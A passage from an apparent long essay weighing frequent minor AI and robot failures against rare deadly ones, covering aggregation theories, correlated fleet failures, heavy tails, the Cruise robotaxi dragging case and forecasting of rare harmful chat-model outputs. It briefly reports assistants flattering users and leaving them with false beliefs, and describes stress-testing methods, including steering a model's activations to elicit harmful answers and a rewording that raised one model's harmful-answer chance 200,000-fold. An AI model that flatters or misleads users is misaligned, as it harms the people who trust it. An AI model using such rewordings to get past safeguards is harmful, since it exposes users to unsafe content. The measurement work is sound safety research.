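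The objection is powerful, but it may rule out too much. Nobody experiences five deaths either, yet most people think we should save five strangers instead of one. Scanlon tries to explain this without adding up harms. If we could save either one stranger or two, and tossed a coin to decide, the second member of the pair could complain that his presence had made no difference. According to *On the Moral Importance of Numbers, Relevance and the Workings of Non-Aggregative Reasoning*, Scanlon thought he could adapt this argument to groups whose harms are smaller than the harm on the other side, but not too much smaller. According to the same article, even philosophers who otherwise avoid aggregation admit that it may have to play some part in such cases.

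Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, writes that he may well have been mistaken to develop a specific moral theory, his contractualism, from the idea of justifying our actions to others. But people who reject contractualism can still think that we should free Jones.

### How small risks become deaths

Many people who would never trade a life for headaches seem to make a similar trade every day. *Headaches* (2006), a post by an economist, points out that coal miners risk their lives so that other people can have heat and electricity. We know some miners will die horribly, but few of us think we have to give up electricity.

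Norcross's main example is the American speed limit. A national limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save many lives each year, and the main cost would be inconvenience. Most people nevertheless think that the country has no duty to impose one. Norcross asks what makes this different from killing someone to cure headaches, and he rejects eight answers, including these:

- *Nobody knows who the victims are.* Norcross imagines a governor who learns that a handful of people have survived a disaster in New York. Dropping a hydrogen bomb on the city would be no better than finding the survivors and shooting them, although nobody would ever learn their names.
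- *The victims accepted the risk or benefited from it.* Some did, but others are children, pedestrians, or people who die from the extra air pollution.
- *A speed limit lets people die and doesn't kill them.* In another of his cases, Fred has the only cure for a town's headaches and passes a drowning baby on his way to the train. If he saves the baby, he will miss the train. Leaving her to drown would only be letting her die, but it seems just as wrong as killing for the same purpose.

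In *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), Norcross turned everyday attitudes to risk into a short argument:

1. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one in a million risk of dying.
2. It is better that five million people each run that risk than that each has a moderate headache for 24 hours.
3. "Better than" is transitive.
4. So it is better that one person dies than that five million people have the headache.

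The first premise is plausible because the five million risks add up to five expected deaths. The second is plausible because many people would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death to avoid a day-long headache. For someone with 40 years left, that risk shortens expected life by about 21 minutes. Taking it makes sense if the headache is at least as bad as losing those 21 minutes, which requires a severity weight of at least about 0.015.

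The usual reply is that a person who takes the risk trades one part of her own life for another, as she might have a painful operation to avoid greater pain later, whereas in the conclusion one person loses her life and others get the benefit. Both premises may seem right only because we look at the same risks in two ways, first adding them up to five deaths and then considering them one person at a time.

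The second premise looks doubtful if we consistently add the risks together, because about five people will die to spare the rest a headache. If we always consider people one at a time, the first premise looks doubtful, because no one's complaint about a one in a million risk is as strong as the complaint of a person who will certainly die. Norcross can accept both premises because he thinks harms to different people add up. Anyone who rejects that view has to decide which way of assessing risk is right.

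### Prospects or outcomes

*Ex ante* contractualists judge a policy by the prospects it gives each person beforehand. *Ex post* contractualists judge it by what will happen to people, even if nobody yet knows who they are. A vaccination case that Frick (2015) uses in *Contractualism and social risk* brings out the difference. A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines:

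| Vaccine | Each child's prospects | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | certain survival with a permanent limp | no deaths, a million limps |
| 2 | 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed, otherwise death | about 1,000 deaths |
| 3 | 999,000 are certain to survive unharmed, and 1,000 known children are certain to die | 1,000 deaths |

Frick defends judging the vaccines by each child's prospects. If each child would do better to take a 1 in 1,000 risk of death than to have a limp for life, every parent has reason to prefer the second vaccine to the first. The third is different, because the 1,000 known children have no chance of benefiting from it. Judged by outcomes, however, the second vaccine is almost as hard to defend as the third. Some children will almost certainly die of the virus, and each could complain that the first vaccine would have left them with only a limp.

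Judging by prospects makes sense of many things people do. A town can allow cars because each resident gains more from driving than she loses through a slightly higher chance of death. But on this view, whether a policy is acceptable depends heavily on who knows which people it will harm. If a laboratory worked out which 1,000 children the second vaccine would fail, the policy would become unacceptable even though no more children would die. Norcross's example of the governor is a good reason to doubt that knowing who the victims will be matters this much.

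A lottery raises another problem for the view that only people's prospects beforehand matter. Suppose doctors could cure five million headaches by killing one sufferer chosen at random. Each sufferer would have a 1 in 5 million chance of dying, and many might accept that. A defender of this view can say that the doctors must justify the killing again after the draw, when the victim no longer has anything to gain. This seems right, but it means that prospects beforehand are not all that matters.

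*On Ex Ante Contractualism* concludes that contractualists should judge by outcomes, because judging by prospects has implications that most of them would find very hard to accept. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, the prospects view also can't explain why people injured by everyday risks are owed reasonable compensation. If the risk was a fair bargain for each of them beforehand, it is unclear what they could complain about afterwards.

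Judging by outcomes has a drawback too. Its simplest form leads back to the paralysis that Fried described, because a predictable death is grounds for a stronger complaint than any one person's lost convenience.

The reply that appeals to trade-offs within one person's life works only if the people who benefit also bear the risk. A robotaxi passenger who saves two seconds at a crosswalk doesn't share the risk to the pedestrian in front of the car. If the same people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, everyone may gain overall. But a wheelchair user who never orders from a delivery robot gets no benefit and still risks having to go into the road to get around one.

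When everyone shares the benefit and the risk equally, judging by prospects gives the same answer as simple addition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a billion people could each avoid five wasted minutes by accepting a 1 in a billion risk of death. The risk would shorten the expected life of someone with 40 years left by about 1.3 seconds, so nearly everyone would take it. One person would probably die, and the others would together avoid about 9,500 person-years of nuisance. The prospects view permits this, even though no viewer's fifteen minutes of football could outweigh Jones's pain. The nuisance claim can therefore be true even on a view that was meant to avoid aggregation.

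### Limited aggregation

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, tries to explain two common judgements. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden instead of saving one person from death. Many would also save the one person instead of sparing any number a very minor harm. On a *limited aggregation* view, harms to different people may be added only when each is large enough to be relevant to the harm on the other side. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, sets out Voorhoeve's rule clause by clause. In slightly simpler words, it is:

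1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete when it is impossible to satisfy all of them.
3. A claim is stronger the more the help would improve the person's well-being, and the worse off she would otherwise be.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough in comparison with the strongest claim that competes with it.
5. Choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, with stronger claims counting for more.

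The fourth clause needs a test of "strong enough". In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar explains Voorhoeve's test using Xavier, who may die, and Yolanda, who has less to lose. Yolanda's claim is irrelevant if she would have a duty to bear her loss to save Xavier. She would have a duty to put up with a headache to save his life, so she can't complain when somebody else saves him and leaves her with the headache. The same is true of everyone else with a headache, so their claims don't count against his. But she would have no duty to give up her legs, so claims to keep one's legs are relevant, and enough of them may outweigh his life.

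Suppose engineers can prevent either one death or a million discourtesies, each to a different person. Anyone would have a duty to put up with a curt reply to save a stranger's life, so none of the million claims is relevant. The engineers should prevent the death, even if the alternative is preventing a billion discourtesies. Under this rule, there is no break-even ratio for discourtesies spread across different people, whatever severity weight a survey might give them.

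But minor failures still count under the rule. Five wasted minutes may well be relevant to someone else's lost half-hour, and then a million such losses count in full against it. Harms between the trivial and the fatal can also count against a death. Sharma and colleagues found users of Claude who had ended relationships or lost money after misleading conversations. A person might have no duty to lose her marriage to save a stranger, and in that case enough ruined marriages could outweigh a life. Designers would need to know how often an assistant causes losses of this size, as well as how often it is rude.

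The result is less clear when each small harm is a risk of death. Suppose a flaw in some cars' brakes gives each of a million people a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Engineers can either repair the flaw or save one known person who is otherwise certain to die.

If the engineers judge by outcomes, they count the roughly ten deaths the flaw will cause. Each is as serious as the death of the one person they could save instead, so they may add the deaths up and should repair the brakes. If they judge by prospects, each of the million people has a claim only to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. Most of us would probably have a duty to run a risk that small to save a stranger, so the million claims are irrelevant, and the engineers should save the one person while about ten others die. Most people would find this hard to accept. Limited aggregation therefore rules out adding up discourtesies,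 but only some versions of it allow adding up small risks.

Lazar looks for a version that avoids both extremes. He agrees that one person's life outweighs any number of headaches when the death is certain. But once the chance of death is low enough, perhaps 1 in 10,000 or lower, he thinks we must prevent the headaches instead. He accepts that if people make enough of these choices, somebody will eventually die for the sake of trivial benefits. He tests five ways of extending the rule to risk and finds one promising. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that no such view can deal with risk acceptably and that we should always aggregate.

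Limited aggregation faces problems even without risk. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* describes a dilemma that Horton raised. Some versions of the view can favor one group over another, then reverse that verdict when the favored group gains more and stronger claims than the other does. Other versions can favor each of two groups over its rival, yet favor the two rivals combined over the two groups combined.

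An invented example shows how the second result can arise. In it, fingers are relevant to legs, and legs to lives, but fingers are not relevant to lives. One life counts as much as 100 people's legs.

- A million people's fingers outweigh two people's legs.
- The legs of 101 people outweigh one life.
- Put the two winners together against the two losers. The life makes the fingers irrelevant, which leaves 101 people's legs against one life and two people's legs. The losing side now wins by 102 to 101.

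Hart considers the first result devastating and the second tolerable, and he thinks a good version of limited aggregation can avoid only the first. The second should still worry a product team, which might correctly approve two software updates one at a time and then find that the same rule rejects them as a package.

Pure aggregation is also hard to accept because, as Hart points out, it would let enough fleeting itches or mildly uncomfortable thoughts outweigh a grave harm. Limited aggregation matches more people's judgements about single cases, but pure aggregation combines cases more consistently.

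### A thousand slights in one life

Suppose a voice assistant slights users 1,000 times in a year, for example by treating a user's accent as a mistake. It could slight 1,000 people once each or one person 1,000 times. If each slight is equally bad, adding them up gives the same total in both cases. But in the second case one person suffers the whole total, so the objection that nobody suffers it doesn't apply.

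The second case may also do much less or much more harm, depending on whether she gets used to the slights or they wear her down. If each slight hurts 0.5 per cent less than the one before, 1,000 slights do as much harm as about 200 that each hurt as much as the first. If each hurts 0.5 per cent more, they do as much harm as about 29,000. Such a small change would be almost impossible to notice from one day to the next.

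Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer shows why asking about one slight at a time can mislead. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 that passes an electric current through his body. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, and he gets $10,000 each time he moves up. He therefore always has a reason to go up, but by setting 1,000 he is in such pain that he would give back all $10 million to return to 0. Norcross answers that some of the steps must have made him less comfortable. If he compared each setting with 0, at some point he would stop saying it felt the same. Similarly, a user may notice nothing when she compares today's remark with yesterday's, but she may notice a great deal when she compares this year with life before the assistant.

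Derek Parfit described a related case in which a thousand torturers each press a button that makes a thousand victims' pain imperceptibly worse, and together they cause agony. Parfit thought that each torturer acts wrongly because of what they do together, even if no victim could notice the effect of any one button. This supports counting tiny effects, but it isn't an example of the nuisance claim, because each victim ends up in agony.

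The literature on *microaggressions* applies similar reasoning to ordinary life. The psychiatrist Chester Pierce introduced the word in 1970 for small slights that Black Americans faced repeatedly, and later writers extended it to other groups. Philosophers such as Christina Friedlaender have argued that much of the harm is cumulative. A man who asks a colleague where she is "really from" may think of it as one harmless question, but she may have heard it hundreds of times. The strength of the effect is disputed. The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld argued in 2017 that researchers had not shown that microaggressions cause the poor mental health that often accompanies reports of them.

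Responsibility is easier to trace when an AI system causes the harm than when 500 strangers each ask the question once and none of them causes most of it. If one assistant mishandles the same accent 500 times, all of the harm comes from a single company's software, and the company could find the pattern in its own records.

Under limited aggregation, whether a million slights could outweigh a death depends on how they are distributed. If they fall on a million people, they can't, because each person has only a trivial claim. If they fall on 1,000 people, each has a claim to avoid 1,000 slights. If that is bad enough to drive someone out of a job or into a serious depression, she might have no duty to bear it to save a stranger, and the 1,000 claims could then be added up against a life. A company that counts only the total number of failures can't tell which situation it has created.

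This also depends on considering a person's experiences with the assistant together. If the company considers each slight separately, every claim looks trivial, even when the same woman is making it for the thousandth time.

### Which claims survive

The views differ most on the nuisance claim. They are mostly compatible with the risk claim, because it compares deaths with deaths. Whether they support the priority claim depends on what everyday design work would achieve.

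| View | Risk claim | Nuisance claim | Priority claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harms add up | allowed | allowed if there are enough minor failures per death | allowed if everyday work prevents more total harm |
| Deaths and nuisance are incommensurable | allowed | false, but the reverse is false too | allowed if everyday work saves more lives |
| No amount of nuisance reaches a death | allowed | ruled out | allowed if everyday work saves at least as many lives |
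| Limited aggregation, by outcomes | allowed | ruled out unless failures pile up on the same people | as in the row above, with the same exception |
| Limited aggregation, by prospects | allowed when everyone shares the risks, doubtful against one certain death | allowed when everyone shares the nuisance and the risk | allowed if each person's prospects improve more |

The choice of view could change what a company making household robots works on. In the earlier example, halving the minor failures would save 174 person-years, and correcting some of the wrong choices in dilemmas would save 73. If all harms add up and a wasted minute is as bad as a lost minute of life, the engineers should work on the minor failures. Under limited aggregation by outcomes, they should work on the dilemmas instead, because correcting those choices would prevent about 1.8 deaths a year and no household would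 lose more than a few hours to the robot.

Judging by each person's prospects again favors reducing minor failures. If each of the million robots serves one person and everyone faces the same risk, halving the minor failures saves each person about 91 minutes a year, while correcting the life-or-death choices saves each about 38 minutes of expected life. Everyone would then prefer fewer minor failures. But if wasting a minute is only a tenth as bad as losing a minute of life, the 91 minutes count as about nine, and everyone would prefer better life-or-death choices.

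Slowing down robots on stairs or cars near parked vans is easier to defend. If it prevents more deaths than better choices in dilemmas would, nobody has to decide how many lost keys are as bad as a death, and all of these views can support it when the people at risk also share the benefits.

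## Rare severe events and failures that occur together

An expected-harm total counts a thousand deaths on one day the same as one death a day for a thousand days. It also depends on the probabilities of events that may never have happened. Both are reasons to distrust comparing minor and grave failures using only averages, because a few disasters may account for most of the grave harm.

### One rescue or a hundred

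Averages are a good guide in some cases, but the philosopher Thoma gives a possible exception in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. An automated rescue centre must send its team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team is certain to save one person. At the second, it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks choosing the sure rescue is neither irrational nor immoral. Someone who chooses it is *risk averse*, meaning she accepts a lower average to avoid the worst outcomes.

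Now suppose a designer has to set one rule for 100 such choices, and the result of each is independent of the others. Always taking the sure rescue saves 100 people. Always taking the risk saves 150 on average, and does worse only if it succeeds 33 times or fewer:

P(33 or fewer successes in 100) = [C(100,0) + C(100,1) + … + C(100,33)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0004

Here C(100,k) is the number of ways to get k successes in 100 attempts. Thoma puts the chance of doing worse at under 0.5 per cent, and it works out to about 0.04 per cent, or 1 in 2,300. At those odds it seems unreasonable to insist on the sure rescue.

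A hundred repetitions are enough only because the risky option is so much better on average. Thoma also considers a version in which the chance of saving three people is 34 per cent, so the risky option saves an average of 1.02 people. After 100 repetitions, the risky rule would still have a 46 per cent chance of doing worse than the sure one. It would take about 27,000 repetitions to bring that chance below 1 per cent.

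A user usually faces a risky choice once, but a designer makes it for many machines. In Thoma's driving example, a car that stays in its lane has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing one person, and a car that changes lanes has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two. A driver might stay in lane to rule out killing two people. But if 100,000 cars did the same, about 300 people would die instead of about 200. Thoma uses the term *moral proxy problem* for the question of whether a machine acts on behalf of its user or of the people who control many machines at once. She leaves the question open because a designer who overrides users imposes one attitude to risk where reasonable people differ, and a designer who follows them almost certainly lets more people die.

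The people in danger may care more about their own chances of survival than about the user's attitude to risk. In the rescue case, one person could be saved at the first accident and three at the second. If these four people didn't know which accident they would be in, each would have a 25 per cent chance of survival under the sure rule and 37.5 per cent under the risky one. This is a good reason to side with the designer when the user is not the one at risk.

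Thoma's argument also applies to a company choosing between reducing frequent small harms and rare large ones. In the hypothetical fleet of a million household robots, halving the minor failures would save a predictable amount of time every year. Correcting one in ten of the wrong choices in dilemmas would save about 1.8 lives a year on average, but nobody in about one year in six. Over a decade it would save about 18 people, so a manager's preference for predictable results is a poor reason to neglect it.

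### A million robots and one fault

Thoma's argument depends on her stated assumption that the repeated cases are independent. Suppose all 100 risky rescues use the same model of helicopter, which has a 50 per cent chance of a hidden fault that grounds the whole fleet. The risky rule still saves 150 people on average, but it now saves either 300 or nobody. Its chance of doing worse than the sure rule is 50 per cent, however many rescues there are.

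AI systems are prone to *correlated failures*, in which many copies fail together because they share software or a supplier. A fleet of a million robots could have either of two hypothetical faults. With the first, each robot independently has a one in a million chance of killing somebody on any given day. With the second, there is a one in a million chance each day that all the robots fail at once and kill a million people.

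| | Robots fail independently | All robots fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths a day | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of deaths a day | 1 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a year without a death | practically zero | 99.96% |
| Chance of a million deaths on one day within ten years | practically zero | about 1 in 270 |

Most real systems lie between these extremes. If N robots each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two, the variance of the number of failures is

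N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ].

With a million robots, a correlation of only 0.001 raises the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, from 1 to about 32. A correlation this weak would be hard to detect by studying any two robots, but it makes bad days much worse.

The second fault isn't obviously worse. Each victim loses as much in either case, and a company that spends more to prevent a million deaths together than to prevent a million separate ones will let more people die on average. But a million deaths at once would also overwhelm hospitals and might leave whole towns unable to recover, so each death should have a higher severity weight. The second fault would also probably go unnoticed until it killed a million people, whereas the first would kill several people within a week, and the manufacturer could then recall the robots.

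A shared defect causes simultaneous failures only if something triggers it everywhere at once. The San Francisco power cut triggered one in Waymo's cars, and the flaw in DJI's servers exposed about 7,000 vacuums at the same time.

### When a few events do most of the harm

Harm has a *heavy tail* if a few extreme events make up much of the total. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event does more harm than x is

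P(harm > x) = (m / x)^α.

Here m is the smallest harm that counts, and α is the *tail index*. Extreme events are more common when α is lower. If α is greater than 1, the worst fraction q of events causes a share q^(1 − 1/α) of the total harm.

| Tail index | Share done by the worst 1% of events | Share done by the worst 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 5% |
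| 1.1 | 66% | 43% |

If the harm from a robot's failures had a tail index of 3, the mildest 99 per cent of failures would do 95 per cent of the harm. With an index of 1.1, they would do only about a third. Two fleets could therefore have the same number of failures, nearly all of them minor, and still differ this much in the share of harm that minor failures cause. At an index of 1 or below, the average harm per failure is infinite, so nobody can calculate expected harm without setting a limit on how severe a failure can be.

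A heavy tail also makes past averages misleading. A company that has recorded 100 incidents has a 37 per cent chance of having seen none of the worst 1 per cent. If it has seen none, the average harm of its recorded incidents would typically be about 4 per cent too low at a tail index of 3. At an index of 1.1, it would be only about a third of the true average, so even an honest report from the company could badly understate the harm its failures do.

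Chat models show some sign that harm is concentrated in a small share of replies. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, gave eleven models 901 socially sensitive prompts, had three AI judges score the replies, and compared each model's average score with its average on the worst 5 per cent of prompts. These averages imply that the worst 5 per cent account for about 53 per cent of the total score for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest average, and about 19 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B, which had the highest. The shares are only a rough indication, because the scores rank replies and don't measure harm to anyone.

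Abhishek and colleagues also claim that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in their worst cases. In their main table, however, the worst cases of models with nearly equal averages differ by less than 10 per cent.

### What a clean record can prove

If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/N. So someone who has seen no events in N trials can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 3/N. The earlier figure of 36 billion miles without a trolley case comes from this rule.

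When failures are correlated, the number of trials, N, is much smaller than the size of the fleet suggests. A million robots working for a day provide a million trials of a fault that affects each robot independently, but only one trial of a fault that affects them all at once. After ten years without such a disaster, the fleet has completed only 3,650 trials, so the daily chance of one could still be as high as 1 in 1,200. If the disaster would kill a million people, a chance that high means an average of about 820 deaths a day. It would take about 8,200 years without a disaster to rule out a daily chance of one in a million.

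Engineers therefore cannot measure the probability of disasters by waiting for them to happen. They have to look for shared causes of failure in the design, test what happens when a shared component fails, and limit how many machines receive a software update at once.

### Estimating answers that tests never show

Chat models are easier to study than robot fleets because researchers can ask the same question thousands of times. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models without trying to get round their safety training. They first took each model's single most likely answer, then drew 10,000 answers to each request at random.

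| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one, 10,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An ordinary test would have rated Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as equally safe. The high figures partly reflect how many answers the researchers drew, since a request counts if just one of its 10,000 answers is harmful. They also depend on the AI judge that scored the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, 63 per cent of requests would get at least one false flag. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge made errors less often than that, at least on that model's answers.

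Generating 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for how much more likely the altered model was to give each answer. If the altered model gives harmful answers half the time and the original gives them once in 10,000, each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely in the altered model, so it counts for 1/5,000. Then 250 harmful answers out of 500 count as 0.05 of an answer, and 0.05 out of 500 is 1 in 10,000, the original model's rate. In the researchers' tests, this method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

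Because the estimates took little compute, researchers could also test how much wording matters. One request, about spreading xenophobia, had less than a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4. A plain rewording had a 19 per cent chance, about 200,000 times higher. A failure that seems rare and random may therefore happen often to people who phrase the request differently, and they can share that wording with others.

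Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, asked how bad the worst request would be among many more requests than a company can test. For each test request they estimated p, the chance that it produces a particular bad output, and turned it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums, suggests that the highest scores should follow a straight line:

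log(1/n) = a × ψ + b

In this equation, ψ is the score that 1 request in n reaches. The researchers fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in a test and extended the line to larger n. They could then use 1,000 requests to make a forecast for 100,000.

When 900 requests were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information came within a factor of ten of the true chance. Across a wider range of tests, 72 per cent did. The method underestimated the danger 34 per cent of the time, while a simpler method that used the whole distribution, rather than only its extreme end, did so 72 per cent of the time.

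Forecasts across the wider range were off by a factor of about 50 on average. If 72 per cent of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. A developer who relied on one forecast could not tell whether it was one of these large misses.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many requests as in the original test, but chat assistants receive billions. They also assumed that later requests would resemble the tested ones, an assumption that may fail as soon as people adapt to a new model. Both methods estimate the chance of harmful text rather than the chance of an injury.

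### The Cruise collision

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), had been causing problems in San Francisco for months before one of its cars seriously injured a pedestrian. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, describes tension with the city over congestion and cars that got in the way of emergency crews.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman crossing against the signal stopped in the road because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her, threw her into the path of an unoccupied Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her at about 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over out of traffic. It dragged her about 20 feet before stopping. According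 to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), she survived with severe injuries.

Suppose her injuries took ten years of healthy life from her, which is an invented figure. Cruise's cars would have had to cause about a million five-minute delays to do as much harm, even if a wasted minute is as bad as a lost minute of healthy life. That is about 1,100 delays for each of the 950 systems that Cruise later recalled, or about 11,000 each if a wasted minute is a tenth as bad.

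All 950 cars covered by Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) had the same defect. They didn't all fail at once, because the defect mattered only after an unusual collision. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo's published figures for human drivers show that average drivers have a crash with serious injury or death about once every 5 million miles. If Cruise's estimate was right, this defect alone would not have made its cars more dangerous than human drivers. But Cruise made that estimate after the collision. To establish beforehand that such events were rarer than one per 100 million miles, it would have needed about 300 million miles of driving without one.

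The crash had far greater consequences for Cruise than the nuisances did. California suspended the company's permits on 24 October, and Cruise soon stopped driverless service everywhere. Its chief executive resigned, and it cut 24 per cent of its staff. The federal regulator NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty because two of Cruise's reports on the crash had left out the dragging. Cruise also agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge over a false report (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). In December 2024, GM said it would stop funding the robotaxi business because of the time and resources the business would need (GM, 2024).

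Koopman argues that Cruise had to shut down mainly because it failed to tell regulators about the dragging, which more than 100 people at the company knew about by the time of those meetings. The company's collapse therefore doesn't measure how bad the collision was, and a company that reported the same injury promptly might have survived. The collapse is better evidence of how quickly a single event can destroy public trust than of how much of the expected harm comes from grave failures rather than minor ones.

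### Few malfunctions are dilemmas

Someone who thinks minor failures matter more than trolley cases can accept everything above and reply that disasters are seldom moral dilemmas. The Cruise car lost track of a pedestrian whom another car had just hit a few feet away. Neither that crash nor the one that killed Elaine Herzberg involved a choice between victims. Koopman reports that the Cruise car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian at all if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Cruise's remedy was a software update that would have kept the car still.

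This reply is right about most of the cases in the public record. Tail risk is a strong reason to spend more on testing, backup systems and human oversight, but a weak reason to spend more on deciding whom a car should hit. However, if rare malfunctions do more harm than all the discourtesies together, the nuisance claim is still false, whether or not the malfunctions were dilemmas.

There are exceptions. In a 2022 recall report, Cruise wrote that one of its cars "had to decide between two different risk scenarios" when a speeding vehicle seemed likely to hit it head-on. The car stopped to make room, and Cruise said the car had chosen the option with the least potential for a serious collision. This is the company's own favourable account, and the car was comparing uncertain risks rather than choosing between known victims. But the choice could still have affected who got hurt, so engineers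 can't assume that a car with good brakes and sensors will never face one like it.

The pull-over manoeuvre also involved a value judgement, made long before the collision. After a crash, a car blocks the road if it stays where it is but may injure someone it hasn't detected if it moves. Cruise said the manoeuvre was supposed to minimise "safety risks and other disruption". How much disruption to accept for a small reduction in risk is the kind of question Himmelreich raises about crosswalks.

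### Minor failures as warnings

The other main reply is that minor failures deserve attention because they warn of severe ones. The classic version of this argument is the accident triangle of Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injured nobody. Many safety managers took this to mean that reducing the accidents at the bottom of the triangle would proportionally reduce the major injuries at the top.

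Critics such as the safety consultant Fred Manuele have objected that nobody can check Heinrich's original records and that serious injuries have not fallen at the same rate as minor ones. The two may have different causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers, and an independent panel later found that the company had treated falling rates of everyday injuries as evidence that its processes were safe. Everyday injuries such as trips and cuts had little to do with whether a tower of fuel would overflow.

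The cause of minor failures matters more than their number, as an invented example shows. A fleet of household robots has 10,000 minor failures a year. In 9,900 of them the robot is rude or gets in the way, and in the other 100 it moves without noticing somebody behind it. The same blind spot also causes three serious injuries a year. Engineers could halve the number of minor failures by making the robots more polite, but all three injuries would still happen. Removing the blind spot would prevent the injuries, even though it would reduce minor failures by only 1 per cent.

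Only some of robotaxis' minor failures are plausible warnings of serious crashes. Waymo's weekly parking tickets in San Francisco rose by about 80 per cent between 2025 and 2026, yet its rate of serious crashes has stayed far below that of human drivers. Evidently, a car that stops illegally to pick someone up isn't necessarily bad at noticing pedestrians. When NHTSA began to investigate Cruise, it had two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. The crosswalk incidents are plausible warnings because they and the crashes may both have come from too little caution around pedestrians.

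Koopman also regards the earlier interference with emergency crews as ample warning that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too soon. The absence of a safety driver is a reasonable common cause, since a person in the car could have moved it out of a fire engine's way and could also have stopped it from driving off with somebody underneath. But almost any earlier trouble can look like a warning after a disaster. Testing whether such incidents predict severe crashes would require comparing many fleets, including those that blocked fire engines but never seriously injured anyone.

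Minor and severe failures in chat assistants may be linked in a similar way. Praising a bad short story may have the same cause as agreeing with a user's delusion, but a curt reply probably doesn't. A company looking for warnings of severe failures should therefore pay more attention to flattery than to curtness.

Reducing minor failures can make severe ones more likely. Koopman suggests that intense criticism of robotaxis stranded in traffic may have encouraged the design that made Cruise's car pull over without waiting for a human. This is a guess about the company's motives, but the trade-off is real. As an invented example, suppose a fleet has a collision every 50,000 miles, and after each one the car waits two minutes for a remote operator, delaying ten people. At Cruise's estimated rate, there would be 200 to 2,000 such waits for each collision with a risk of serious injury. The delays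 would total 3 to 28 days of people's time, much less than one pedestrian could lose to a serious injury.

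## Moral fault or poor product quality

An expected-harm total leaves out whether anybody did something wrong. Five lost minutes add the same amount to it whether a robot had a weak battery or its maker knowingly left a fault in place. A kettle that takes too long to boil is a bad product, but nobody resents it. On the *quality framing*, a curt chatbot is also just a bad product, and the remedy is a better chatbot or a refund. On the *moral framing*, the person who got the curt reply has suffered a small wrong, and somebody has to answer for it.

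### A machine without ill will

The philosopher P. F. Strawson pointed out in 1962 that if a man treads on your hand, it may hurt as much whether he does it by accident or out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt in a way you won't resent the accident. Resentment is a reaction to someone's attitude, and a delivery robot that cuts in front of a pedestrian presumably has no attitude towards her, so "rude" describes only how its behaviour looks.

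Some design research uses the quality framing without arguing for it. *Towards a Sociolinguistics-Based Framework for the Study of Politeness in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) offers rules of communication as design principles and discusses politeness as a possible way to improve people's experience of a robot. It also quotes the linguist Robin Lakoff, who described politeness as offering good intentions and civility as withholding bad ones. A machine with no intentions can't do either, though it can produce the right words.

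A customer who finds one assistant preachy can also switch to another within minutes, and the first company loses her business. Some people enjoy a robot that swears and others find it offensive, so a choice of products may suit them better than a single moral standard. But switching only helps when customers notice the fault and dislike it. Claude's users gave favourable ratings to conversations that had left them with false beliefs, and a family won't replace its vacuum over a leak it never hears about.

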